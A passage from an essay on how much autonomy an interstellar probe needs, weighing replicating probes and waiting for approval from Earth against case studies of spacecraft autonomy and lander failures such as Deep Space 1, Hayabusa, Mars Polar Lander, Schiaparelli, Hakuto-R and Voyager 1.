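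Close to home, a civilization may not need replicating probes at all. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, calculated how quickly replicating and ordinary probes would send back reports. Ordinary probes that each visited one star did better in searches of up to about 1,000 stars, or within about 100 light-years, while replicating probes did better beyond that. On these figures, a civilization would have good reason to use replicating probes between 100 and 250 light-years from home, and could still approve every launch without slowing them down.

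### Reasons not to wait

A probe wears out while it waits for a reply. Freitas gives a way to estimate the mass of spares it would need, based on the 20 tonnes of workshops and spares that Daedalus needed to maintain a 450-tonne payload for 50 years. That is about 0.09 per cent of the payload's mass per year. At that rate, waiting for one reply at Proxima uses spares equal to 0.8 per cent of the payload's mass. Waiting 200 years uses 18 per cent, and waiting 20,000 years uses almost 18 times the payload's mass.

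A dormant probe might need fewer spares than a working one. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if designers can make a probe's contents inert for an interstellar flight, they can probably make them inert for much longer. Nobody has tested this over centuries, and radiation damages electronics even when they are switched off. A probe that depends on the spares it carries would decay slightly if it waited a decade, but it probably could not survive a wait of many millennia.

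A probe that can build copies of itself can also build spares, so it is better able to wait. Freitas suggests that his factory might last 5,000 years, long enough to hear an answer from Earth at up to 2,500 light-years, and that the machines might then be able to rebuild it from stored instructions. According to *Chapter 6 More Recent Developments*, part of a history of self-replicating machines, Tipler argued that a replicating probe cannot become obsolete, because people can radio it instructions for making the latest devices after it arrives. This makes waiting more attractive, as long as somebody at home is still sending instructions.

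Rival civilizations, if there are any, are a better reason to hurry. In 100,000 years of travel and waiting, not counting building time, probes that asked nobody would get 10,000 light-years from home. Probes that waited at each stop for an answer from the previous one would get about 8,300 light-years, and probes that waited for an answer from Earth would get about 940. A civilization that wanted to claim distant stars before its rivals would find it very hard to accept a rule that probes must ask Earth.

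At any single star, arriving second may matter much less. Freitas estimated that the atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter holds enough fuel for about ten trillion of his starships, so one rival probe would leave plenty if it took only what it needed. A rival that tried to keep others out would be a real obstacle. If Tipler is right that nobody else is out there, the main rivals would come from the same home, and they could negotiate before launch without any light-lag. Competition puts a probe that waits at a disadvantage, perhaps a large one, but does not prevent it from waiting.

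A probe can easily consult the machine at the previous stop, but if that machine has the same design and data, it will tend to make the same mistakes. Comparing their answers could reveal an error caused by damage to one computer, but not an error that the designers built into both.

The previous stop can't give the new probe fresher advice from people, either. A broadcast from Earth reaches that stop 10 years before it reaches the new probe, but a question sent back 10 light-years takes 20 years to bring an answer, so the new probe could hear the broadcast sooner by listening for itself. The extra 20 per cent therefore allows a check on faulty hardware but not human control, which would require the much longer delay of asking Earth.

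People may not be willing to wait that long. Valdes and Freitas found that replicating probes have the advantage in programmes lasting more than 10,000 years, and they noted that the best strategy depends on how committed the society is. If people lose interest, a probe waiting for permission cannot tell whether they have refused, failed to receive the question or stopped listening. No answer can come by then, but the probe can keep waiting for as long as its hardware lasts.

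The harm done by a rule that treats silence from home as a refusal depends on what the probe is for. A survey probe collects data for people at home, so little is lost if it stops when nobody is listening. A probe that carries the means to found a colony could still achieve its purpose after its makers had gone, and the rule could cause that whole mission to fail.

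## How much do spacecraft already decide for themselves?

Spacecraft in the solar system already make some of the decisions that a probe at another star would have to make, because a delay of even minutes prevents controllers on Earth from helping with a landing or a collision. Most of the missions below succeeded, but faulty onboard logic has also destroyed landers, and ground teams have rescued spacecraft that their own software could not save. The missions below are therefore a better guide to what bounded autonomy can do than to how often it fails.

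### A program in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a spacecraft built to test new technology. Ground teams usually controlled a spacecraft by sending it a long list of timed commands, which they had checked against every known operating rule. The Remote Agent's operators instead told it which goals to achieve in a given period, and the program worked out the commands (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

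Its planner turned the goals into a schedule, using engineers' rules about what the craft could do and which activities would conflict. The executive broke each scheduled activity into commands, sent them and checked the results. The diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared incoming readings with a model of the hardware to infer what had failed, and recommended a recovery action. If the executive could neither carry out a plan nor repair it, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

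Engineers tested the Remote Agent with simulated faults that it could not distinguish from real ones. In one test, the camera's power switch stuck in the "on" position. The plan required the camera to be off, so the planner made a new plan that left it on. In another, a thruster stuck in the "off" position, and the Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters, as SpaceDaily reported. The program could combine activities and repairs in sequences nobody had written out, although engineers had described the individual activities and components beforehand.

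The first plan in flight demonstrated this by accident. The spacecraft's file of asteroids to photograph differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner searched for a solution along a path that the team had never seen in ground tests. It still produced a correct plan.

The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine on schedule. Two processes in its executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. The deadlock depended on which process ran first, and the order that caused it had never come up in thousands of runs on the ground. Livingstone's models described the spacecraft, so they didn't cover faults in the Remote Agent's own code.

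The team stopped the experiment and found the cause by late afternoon. Mission managers chose not to send the team's patch because it needed more testing, but they allowed a new six-hour run three days after the failure. That run met the remaining objectives. If the spacecraft had been at Proxima, the ground team could not have stopped the program until more than eight years after it failed.

Deep Space 1 was in no danger, and a single command from Earth or from the craft's ordinary fault-protection software could shut the Remote Agent off. On an interstellar probe, an independent timer could trigger such a command whenever a planned step fell far behind schedule. This could leave the probe in safe mode until somebody found the bug.

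### Twelve years of choosing pictures

The Remote Agent's two runs lasted less than two days in total. A later program, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, operated the NASA satellite Earth Observing-1 from 2004 to 2017. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes how it worked.

People on the ground sent the satellite a list of places to watch, such as Mount Etna. After it photographed one, the software searched the image for floods, melting or freezing ice, clouds that spoiled the view, and hot spots that might be fresh lava. Depending on what it found, it could request another picture on a later orbit, send the full data home, send a short summary or delete the image. A planner called CASPER then fitted any new request into the schedule. If two activities together needed more power than the satellite had, for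 example, CASPER could move or delete one, and it kept making such repairs until no conflicts remained.

The engineers used overlapping checks to protect a satellite whose mission had cost more than $100 million. For example, an instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so they used four safeguards. Operators checked that every command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off. CASPER scheduled the two commands together, the program that issued them timed how long the instrument stayed on, and the satellite's basic flight software would shut it down if the other checks failed.

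According to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*, the system acquired over 67,000 images and issued about three million commands. It and a related planner on the ground controlled everything the satellite did except its orbital manoeuvres. The onboard software could use about four million instructions per second, several hundred times fewer than a desktop computer of the time could run.

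The summaries would be even more useful to a probe with a weak radio. One observation by Earth Observing-1 produced more than 20 gigabits of data, which would take four years to send at Voyager 1's 160 bits per second. Volcanic activity typically covered only 5 to 30 pixels of an image, and sending just the key data for those pixels reduced the volume by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A reduction of that size would cut the four years to between 3.5 and 35 hours, but scientists would never see the data the software left out.

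Most of the satellite's detectors looked for things that scientists had named beforehand. One experimental detector instead flagged anything that looked unlike its surroundings, and it picked out buildings in rural Thailand. A narrow program thus found something without having a description of it, which is slight evidence against moving straight from step 3 to step 4. Identifying the flagged patches as buildings is a separate task, and identifying such patches would be harder on another planet.

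### Driving on Mars

Mars rovers divide the work in a similar way. People choose a destination and mark keep-out zones. Perseverance's navigation software, AutoNav, then maps the ground ahead from pairs of camera images and chooses a path around the rocks as the rover drives.

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). It had covered 45.22 kilometres, more than 90 per cent of it with AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). The older rovers Spirit and Opportunity drove about 5 per cent of their distance with an earlier version. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at 6.2 per cent for Curiosity, which landed in 2012.

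The figure of 90 per cent somewhat overstates how much of the route the rover chose. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for driving up to December 2025, but reports that the rover was free to steer around obstacles for only 75 per cent of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth exactly for 23 per cent. The 90 per cent figure probably counts all the ground that AutoNav assessed, including stretches where it could not change the path. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) used this measure when they reported that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the rover's first 17.7 kilometres.

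Engineers had set AutoNav to avoid slopes steeper than 16 degrees, and for two months in 2024 the rover could not use it because the terrain was too steep or too rocky. A group of engineers ran simulations, raised the slope limit and rewrote parts of the software.

Later that year, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that it could not measure its own movement from its camera images. The failures ended two drives early. For the third, human planners switched off the rule that had stopped the rover and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's mechanical design that it could free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground there was firm. They judged that the safety rule was stricter than it needed to be, which AutoNav could not do. A rover at Proxima could safely stop and wait for the same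 advice, but two such stops could delay it by 17 years.

Until February 2026, Perseverance also relied on people to tell it exactly where it was. Small errors in its estimated position added up as it drove, and it might stop early because it could no longer be sure it was clear of hazards. An answer from Earth could take a day or more. *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover, describes software that matches a panorama from the rover's cameras with a map made from orbit. The software takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. In tests on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right position every time.

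This software runs on a commercial processor whose memory has deteriorated on Mars, so the rover calculates its position more than once and accepts the answer only if the results agree. Maimone and colleagues report that in the first operational use, one run failed because of a memory error and the next two gave identical positions.

Rovers can also choose what to study. A program called AEGIS finds rocks in a camera image, ranks them by features that scientists have specified, such as brightness and shape, and points an instrument at the best one. Raymond Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that on Curiosity, AEGIS selected the kind of material scientists wanted 93 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 24 per cent from aiming blindly at a fixed spot. AEGIS made these choices before anyone on Earth had seen the new location, but scientists had already decided what a good target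 was.

### How Hayabusa lost its robot

Keeping a decision on Earth can also cause a loss. In November 2005, the Japanese spacecraft Hayabusa was at Itokawa, an asteroid about 500 metres long, with a 591-gram hopping robot called MINERVA on board. A signal took more than half an hour to travel to Earth and back, so MINERVA's designers built it to explore the surface by itself, but its release required a command from Earth.

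The ground team first planned to release the MINERVA robot during a practice descent on 4 November. According to the Japanese space agency, JAXA, controllers called off the descent after Hayabusa's navigation computer detected bad data. They tried again on 12 November. The plan was to release the robot 70 metres above the surface while Hayabusa moved at less than 5 centimetres a second relative to the asteroid (Yoshimitsu, Kubota and Nakatani, 2006, *MINERVA Rover which Became a Small Artificial Solar Satellite*).

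McKee (2005), in *Robot asteroid-explorer is lost in space*, describes what went wrong. The team had been estimating Hayabusa's height from its speed and a laser altimeter, but the slope of the ground had distorted the altimeter's readings. When later readings showed that the craft was much lower than they had thought, below 100 metres, they decided to release MINERVA. Just then, the main radio link was switching from an antenna in Japan to one in Australia, and the team had no information about the craft's vertical motion for 40 minutes. Hayabusa was automatically firing its thrusters about every ten minutes to avoid sinking too low, and the team did not realize that it had just done so.

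The command left Earth at 06:08 Universal Time and reached Hayabusa at 06:24. By then the thrusters had lifted the craft to about 200 metres, and it was climbing at 15 centimetres a second, faster than the roughly 13 centimetres a second needed to escape Itokawa's gravity. Hayabusa released MINERVA as commanded, and MINERVA drifted into orbit around the Sun.

Confirmation of the release reached Earth at 06:40, and the team thought it had succeeded. MINERVA's developer, Tetsuo Yoshimitsu, says in JAXA's *Hayabusa's Return Journey to Earth* that they noticed the problem three hours later. The robot was still transmitting, but if it had landed, it would have lost sunlight and gone silent as the asteroid turned. Contact lasted 18 hours, and the robot worked normally throughout. Its software had classified its tumbling as a hop. It was programmed to discard pictures of empty space, and the only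 picture it sent back showed Hayabusa's solar panel.

An unbroken radio link would have helped, but the team still would not have had a live view. SpaceRef's *Hayabusa Releases Minerva; Contact Possibly Lost* (2005) puts Hayabusa 289,391,630 kilometres from Earth that day, or 16.1 light-minutes. Even with continuous data, the newest reading would have been 16 minutes old when the team sent the command and 32 minutes old when the command arrived. In 32 minutes, Hayabusa would typically have fired its thrusters about three times. The team could have tried to predict the cycle, but a small timing error would have put the release in the wrong part of it.

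A simple check on board could have prevented the loss. The team could have instructed Hayabusa to wait until it was low and not climbing before releasing MINERVA. A check on height alone might have failed, since the altimeter had already misled the team. But Yoshimitsu considered the upward speed the most serious problem, and thought MINERVA might have landed even from 200 metres if the craft had been moving towards the asteroid. Hayabusa's computer was controlling the thrusters, so it had more recent information about that motion than anyone on Earth.

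Soon afterwards, the NASA scientist Donald Yeomans said that to place a package on such a small body, a spacecraft "needs to be autonomous and very smart" (*Unbowed by Robot Loss, Japan's Asteroid Probe Readies For Touchdown*). The loss of MINERVA supports his point about autonomy, but not the claim that the spacecraft must be very smart. Hayabusa needed the authority to delay the release, but a rule that checked its height and speed would have been enough to make that decision.

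### Touching and hitting asteroids

Eight days later, Hayabusa itself landed on Itokawa. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) reports that controllers on the ground commanded the final vertical descent and that the craft landed within about 30 metres of its target. Its successor, Hayabusa2, reached the asteroid Ryugu in 2018 and delivered two new hopping robots to the surface that September.

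The asteroid Ryugu was much rougher than Hayabusa2's planners had expected. They had hoped to find a flat area about 100 metres across but found none, and they postponed the first touchdown from October 2018 to February 2019 while they worked out a more precise method. They chose a clear patch six metres wide, near a reflective marker that the craft had already dropped. During the final descent, Hayabusa2 tracked the marker with its camera, steered relative to it, and touched down about a metre from the centre of the patch.

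NASA's OSIRIS-REx team had a similar surprise at the asteroid Bennu. They had designed the mission for a clear area 50 metres across, but the site they chose had a safe area only 16 metres across. They therefore used Natural Feature Tracking, which compared pictures taken during the descent with landmarks the team had catalogued from detailed maps. The craft also carried a hazard map and was to back away at about five metres above the ground if its software predicted that it would touch a dangerous spot. In October 2020, with signals taking 18.5 minutes to reach it, OSIRIS-REx touched Bennu within a metre of the target. Its software could correct the path and call off the attempt, but could not choose a different site.

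In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck Dimorphos, a moon about 160 metres wide that orbits the asteroid Didymos, at about six kilometres a second. DART had no detailed map of its target, and its navigation software steered for the last four hours. The software had to find both bodies in the camera images, tell them apart and aim for the smaller one, which was visible as a separate object only for about the last hour.

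This closely resembles a fly-by at another star, because nobody had seen the shape of Dimorphos before DART arrived. But astronomers had already worked out its orbit and approximate size from a distance, so the designers could tell the software what to look for. A probe heading for a known planet would have similar help from telescopes at home. It could use the same methods to track a moon that nobody had predicted, but it would need some other rule to decide whether to use its limited observing time on that moon.

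### General-purpose models

The newest systems come closer to the general intelligence of step 4. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model studied images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Human planners normally do this work.

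The model ran on Earth. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that JPL's engineers gave it information from their years of driving rovers, and that it wrote its commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. During the drives, the rover's existing navigation software assessed possible paths between the waypoints.

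The drives show that a general-purpose model can do part of the ground team's job, but not that the job requires such a model, because a program designed only to plan routes might do it just as well. They also provide little evidence about whether such a model could run on a spacecraft. Perseverance's main computers are based on hardware introduced in 1997, and its faster commercial processor is of a kind used in smartphones in the mid-2010s.

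Smaller models have run in space. In late 2025, the company Starcloud ran Gemma, a language model from Google, on a satellite carrying a powerful Nvidia processor. The model answered text prompts but did not control the satellite.

Narrow image-analysis software already makes some choices onboard. Chien and Troesch (2015), in *Heuristic Onboard Pointing Re-scheduling for an Earth Observing Spacecraft*, note that Earth Observing-1 took about an hour to analyse an image and respond. In a 2025 JPL test, the small satellite CogniSAT-6 looked ahead along its orbit, checked for clouds with onboard software and decided within 90 seconds whether to photograph the ground below. Ninety seconds is fast enough to be useful in many fly-bys, but not in the last seconds of a pass at a fifth of the speed of light.

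### How long people left them alone

People had studied the places where all these spacecraft worked, though only from a distance in DART's case. People also set the spacecraft's goals, every few days or weeks on the longer missions. A team of up to 60 engineers has operated Perseverance's driving, arm and sampling systems, and the rover's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres, according to Verma and colleagues. Earth Observing-1 followed a one-week plan.

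A signal's round trip to Proxima takes about 440 times as long. No mission described here has operated for close to that long without people who could respond to what it found.

Much of what those people did was not urgent. They raised AutoNav's slope limit, found new ways to land on Ryugu and Bennu, and improved a model of how Earth Observing-1's main instrument heated up, which let the satellite take a third more images. A ground team could do the same kind of work for a probe at Proxima if the probe could wait. At that distance, the four-month postponement at Ryugu would have lasted nearly nine years, and longer if the engineers had needed a second set of measurements.

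## When onboard rules failed, what kind of judgment would have helped?

Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R crashed, and Mars Polar Lander very probably did, while their software was following its designers' instructions. In each case, the software was wrong about where the ground was. These losses are the best evidence against bounded autonomy, because a probe at another star would also have to land without help. The strength of that evidence depends on what would have saved the landers, which could be anything from one more line of code to superhuman judgment.

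### A touchdown at 1,500 metres

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. To save money, the project had decided not to send data during the descent, so investigators had no record of the landing. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) names an early engine shutdown as the most probable cause, but investigators could not rule out six other plausible causes.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two "contact" readings in a row as a landing. JPL reconstructed the likely sequence:

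1. At about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute, the legs swung out. The jolt produced a false contact signal, which in tests typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software stored a touchdown for that leg. It did not erase this record when the signal stopped.
3. About 63 seconds later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors stuck on "contact". The jolt was long over, so every sensor passed.
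4. The software then consulted the stored record, found a touchdown and shut down the engines.

The lander would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later, at about 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4.

Engineers fixed the next lander's software by adding one line that reset the record before each new reading. The system requirements had included a rule that should have prevented the problem, which was to ignore the sensors until the last few metres of the descent, but the team left it out when they wrote the software requirements.

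The team had several chances to catch the mistake. A test in June 1997 showed the false signals. Programmers met to review the code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. A year later, a test of the whole leg system did not show the problem because technicians had followed a faulty drawing and wired the sensors wrongly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. In late 1999, more than 50 senior experts searched for anything that might go wrong during the landing. They listed this failure, then dropped it after the manufacturer described how the software worked.

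After the crash, an engineer found the flaw by accident while testing the next lander. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. Spaceflight Now reported that in four of five tests on that lander, the sensors tripped when the legs deployed.

A passenger with ordinary common sense would have known that a lander hanging from a parachute had not touched down, and would have had about a minute to cancel the false record of touchdown. Once the engines stopped, it would have been too late for almost anyone to help. The experts on Earth had far longer and still missed the flaw, so a superhuman reviewer might have done better. But that reviewer could have worked at the factory before launch, where communication delays don't matter.

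### A height below the ground

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli sent data during its descent to Mars on 19 October 2016, so investigators could follow its errors almost second by second. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deployed and the lander swung sharply | The lander was almost upside down |
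| 14:46:19 | The radar came on and measured distance correctly | The lander was below ground |
| 14:46:46 | The software began its final descent routine | The lander was low enough to drop its parachute |
| 14:46:49 | The parachute and rear cover separated | The lander was still below ground |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stopped after three seconds, at about 3.7 kilometres | The lander needed no more braking |
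| 14:47:28 | The lander hit Mars at about 150 metres a second | The landing was already over |

The lander tracked its orientation by adding up measurements of how fast it was turning. When the parachute opened, it turned faster than its sensor could measure, which set a flag marking the sensor as saturated. While the flag was set, the software calculated the orientation as if the lander were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth. This made the orientation estimate wrong by about 165 degrees.

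The software calculated the lander's height by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres straight down would become a height of about −3.9 kilometres.

The software detected that the radar disagreed with its own estimate. But its designers had expected such a conflict only if the radar failed, and they knew the lander could not land without radar. So after more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar anyway and combined its readings with the wrong tilt.

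Engineers had expected the flag to stay on for 15 milliseconds, but it stayed on longer, and nobody had measured how long it lasted. Tolker-Nielsen says the landing would probably have succeeded with a 15-millisecond flag. The team's parachute model was also too gentle. When NASA ran its more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated landings exceeded the sensor's limit.

The inquiry board recommended simple checks, such as rejecting a negative height or a fall from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second. A lander also needs a fallback for when a check rejects its data. The board thought Schiaparelli might have landed even after the error by using its radar to work out which way was down and switching to a backup landing routine. A person might have reached the same idea by noticing that an upside-down lander could not get radar echoes from the ground. They would have had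 30 seconds between the radar switching on and the parachute's release.

### A correct reading over a crater

Hakuto-R, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed in April 2023 because a plausibility check rejected correct altitude readings. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, it passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high and its measured altitude jumped. ispace (2023) found that the gap between the measurement and the software's own estimate was larger than expected, so the software classed the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

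The software's altitude estimate reached zero when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. By then the lander had slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned for touchdown. It kept descending at that speed, which would have taken more than 80 minutes to bring it to the surface, but it ran out of fuel first and fell.

The designers had added the filter to protect Hakuto-R from a broken sensor, but it rejected a correct height measurement. One of the checks that the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended, a limit on how fast the measured height can change, could have made the same error over the same cliff. Schiaparelli's own software had used a bad estimate of tilt. More checks will not help if the software cannot determine which of two conflicting values is wrong.

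A map of the terrain could have settled the conflict on Hakuto-R, because it would have shown a cliff where the altitude jumped. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the ground along the new route. The software could also have had a rule to check the rejected sensor again if the estimated height stayed at zero and the legs touched nothing.

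Communication delay had almost nothing to do with this crash. Even people close enough to help have to understand the problem in time. ispace's control centre was receiving flight data, but the company worked out the lander's true height only after the crash.

ispace lost its second lander in June 2025. According to Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, the company's investigations found problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

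### What would have been enough

| Lander | Smallest likely remedy | How engineers could have found the fault | When common sense on board could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | One line to reset the touchdown record | Repeat the leg test with correct wiring | In the minute before the engines stopped |
| Schiaparelli | A shorter sensor flag | Measure the flag and simulate rougher parachute openings | In the 30 seconds before the parachute separated |
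| Hakuto-R | A height check that allowed for the terrain | Simulate the actual route | Between the crater rim and the loss of fuel |

These remedies look easy partly because investigators had already found the causes. Before a landing, engineers must guess which checks will matter. JPL considered 33 ways Mars Polar Lander could have failed, and those were only the ones its investigators thought of. A defender of step 4 can fairly argue that no list of possible failures will ever be complete, and that an onboard mind with common sense would not need one. Such a mind could reject a reported touchdown in mid-air or a height below ground without a separate rule for each.

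This is a good argument for some general understanding on board, but it would have to work within seconds, using the same imperfect sensors. It would also need authority to overrule the flight software. Hakuto-R's filter had authority to overrule a sensor, and the lander crashed because the filter did so. A more capable system might use such authority better, but its makers would have to establish this before launch, using simulations that might leave out the same cliff or the same violent parachute motion.

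The crashes give no comparable support to step 5. Someone with modest training could understand why a lander cannot be underground. An onboard supervisor might have to react faster than a person, but speed at one task is not superhuman judgment. The earlier failures didn't require superhuman judgment either, since a timer could have caught the Remote Agent's deadlock and a check on height and speed could have saved MINERVA.

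### Ten days from Pluto

People have had more success with faults that left them time to think. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, controllers lost its signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and recovered it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA. The onboard autopilot had switched to the backup computer, put the craft into safe mode and started transmitting to Earth.

Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports project manager Glen Fountain's explanation that the main computer overloaded because it was compressing old data while writing the fly-by commands to its permanent memory. The team knew the backup computer would need about an hour to make contact. They listened on the backup radio channel and found the signal when they expected it. They then compared the craft's data with the tasks they had given it.

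NASA concluded that the cause was a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands, not a hardware or software failure. People on Earth had therefore both caused the problem and solved it. An onboard planner might have prevented it by not scheduling two such demanding jobs together, much as the planner on Earth Observing-1 avoided scheduling more work than the satellite's power could support.

To repair the problem, the team only had to reload the fly-by commands and avoid the same combination of jobs. The mission's lead scientist, Alan Stern, chose to suspend science until the fly-by sequence began on 7 July so that everyone could concentrate on the recovery. The mission lost 30 of 496 planned observations, none of them essential to its main goals. Stern had to judge what mattered most, but the priorities were clear enough that the whole team agreed.

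Safe mode was a sensible default ten days before the encounter but would have been a terrible one during the fly-by, so the designers had already replaced it with a different rule for that period. If the computer reset, it would restart and rejoin its timetable within about seven minutes. The team had planned each of the most important observations twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that one reset could not spoil both attempts.

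### Voyager's missing data

Voyager 1's fault of November 2023 was harder to diagnose. The craft sent a radio signal with no usable data in it, so engineers had to repair a computer that could not report its own condition. They worked through the problem in stages:

1. They traced the fault to the flight data system, the computer that packages measurements for transmission, and tried restarting it. That did not help.
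2. In March 2024, they sent a command intended to make the computer skip past damaged parts of its program. The reply was not in the usual format, but an engineer managed to decode it and found a copy of the computer's entire memory.
3. They compared this with an older copy and found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt. The likely cause was a single failed chip.
4. No free block of memory was large enough for the lost code. They split the code into pieces, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them.
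5. In April, they moved the code that handled engineering data and could read the craft's condition again. They then moved the code for science data, and normal science resumed by June.

This work drew on documents from the 1970s and a detailed understanding of how the old program fitted together. The designers had not written a procedure for losing that chip, so the team had to form a theory from very little evidence, recognize that an unexpected reply was useful, and invent a repair. This case is a better example for step 4 than any of the crashes, because adding a single missing check could not have replaced all of that reasoning.

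A future designer could turn part of the repair into a rule. A computer can test its own memory, keep spare copies of its programs and move them away from a bad chip without understanding anything else about the mission. Such a rule would handle another memory fault, but not a new kind of fault.

Voyager 1's two most recent problems, a lost signal and a thruster fault, came close together. Controllers could not detect its signal on 18 and 19 October 2026, but it returned on 20 October before they had sent any commands to deal with the problem. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had turned on, a swap that the craft makes automatically when its computers detect a fault. The craft had recovered without anyone knowing what was wrong, and engineers were still looking for the cause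 of the lost signal at the end of October.

On 14 November, the team learned that Voyager 1 had again stopped sending science and engineering data, though it was still transmitting a strong carrier signal, as it had in 2023. Foust reports that the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, was confident that data would return but advised patience because of the distance. On 27 November, NASA said the team was still trying to identify the fault. On 2 December, Tangermann reported no recovery and noted NASA's suggestion that the work could take months.

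### When each question takes 8.5 years

Signals took about nine hours to travel to New Horizons near Pluto and back, according to The Planetary Society's *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby*. After regaining contact, the team had 69 hours before the fly-by sequence started, enough for at most seven exchanges one after another. Seven exchanges with a probe at Proxima Centauri would take about 60 years.

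The 2023 Voyager repair needed at least three exchanges: one to get the memory copy, one to restore engineering data and one to restore science data. At Proxima, those three would take more than 25 years even if every command worked the first time. The Voyager team also had attempts that failed.

A fly-by probe would have even less time for a slow repair. At 0.2c, it would reach Proxima 21.25 years after launch, and if it sent Earth a question t years after launch, the answer would arrive 1.5t years after launch. Seven successive exchanges would fit before the encounter only if the probe sent its first question within 21.25/1.5<sup>7</sup> years of launch, or about 15 months. A question sent in the last seven years would get no answer before the encounter, so the probe would need something like New Horizons' fly-by rule for the last third of its journey.

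Engineers could save time by putting many tests into one message. Suppose a diagnosis takes seven yes-or-no tests, and each result determines which test comes next. Sending one test at a time would take seven exchanges. Engineers could instead send the whole decision tree, with 2<sup>7</sup> − 1 = 127 tests, and let the probe follow the branch that matched its results. The probe would run only seven of the tests and would not need general intelligence.

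This works only if the engineers have anticipated the possible results. Voyager's memory copy arrived in a form they had not expected, and a fixed decision tree might have discarded it as noise. A careful team would therefore have the probe save unexpected results and send them home, although this would require another exchange with Earth.

A duplicate spacecraft on Earth would help as well. Engineers found Mars Polar Lander's flaw on its successor, without any data from the lander that crashed. With a duplicate of the interstellar probe, engineers could try a hundred repairs before sending the best few to Proxima. The duplicate would share the probe's design mistakes, but engineers would have to identify a worn valve or failed chip on the probe before they could reproduce the fault.

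The probe also has to keep listening while it waits, and Mars Polar Lander had a second bug that could have prevented this. Its software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no commands arrived for a set time. But after landing, the countdown would not start until the lander had received a command, which was impossible if the main receiver had failed. Even without this error, the 24-hour timer would never have run out, because it restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep and the lander never stayed awake that long.

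JPL found that a separate backup sequence could still have saved the lander in some cases. It would have switched receivers at a fixed time, a few days after landing, if no new commands had arrived. A probe at Proxima would need a similar rule that works without a correct diagnosis, because people on Earth cannot repair a craft that no longer receives their commands.

Step 4 becomes much more plausible for a probe that cannot keep working and stay in contact for decades, because the probe would have to do more of the ground team's reasoning itself. It would need to reason as well as a good team of engineers with the right documents. That is demanding, since no single member of the Voyager team had to know everything, but the repairs were within human ability.

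A mission could also send several probes and accept some losses. This protects it from random failures, but every copy of Mars Polar Lander would have carried the same software flaw. If the first probe crashed at Proxima, a correction could reach the star 8.5 years later, plus the time engineers needed to find the cause, and probes arriving after that could use it. Engineers would need the first probe to transmit throughout its descent, as Schiaparelli did, or the later ones might repeat its mistake.

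## How much can be settled before launch?

Step 3 of the argument is that nobody can specify all of a probe's decisions beforehand. This is plainly true if it means that nobody can list every situation and write a response to each. The engineers behind the crashed landers could not do so for a descent lasting minutes. But designers can settle a decision without foreseeing the situation that calls for it. For example, the rule "If anything happens that is not on this list, stop and wait" covers every event they did not list.

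Designers cannot promise that the response will be good, and stopping to wait is a terrible response halfway through a landing. Step 3 therefore makes more sense as a claim that the probe will do badly too often, however carefully people write its instructions. Whether this is true depends on what kind of instructions they write and how much harm the bad cases would do.

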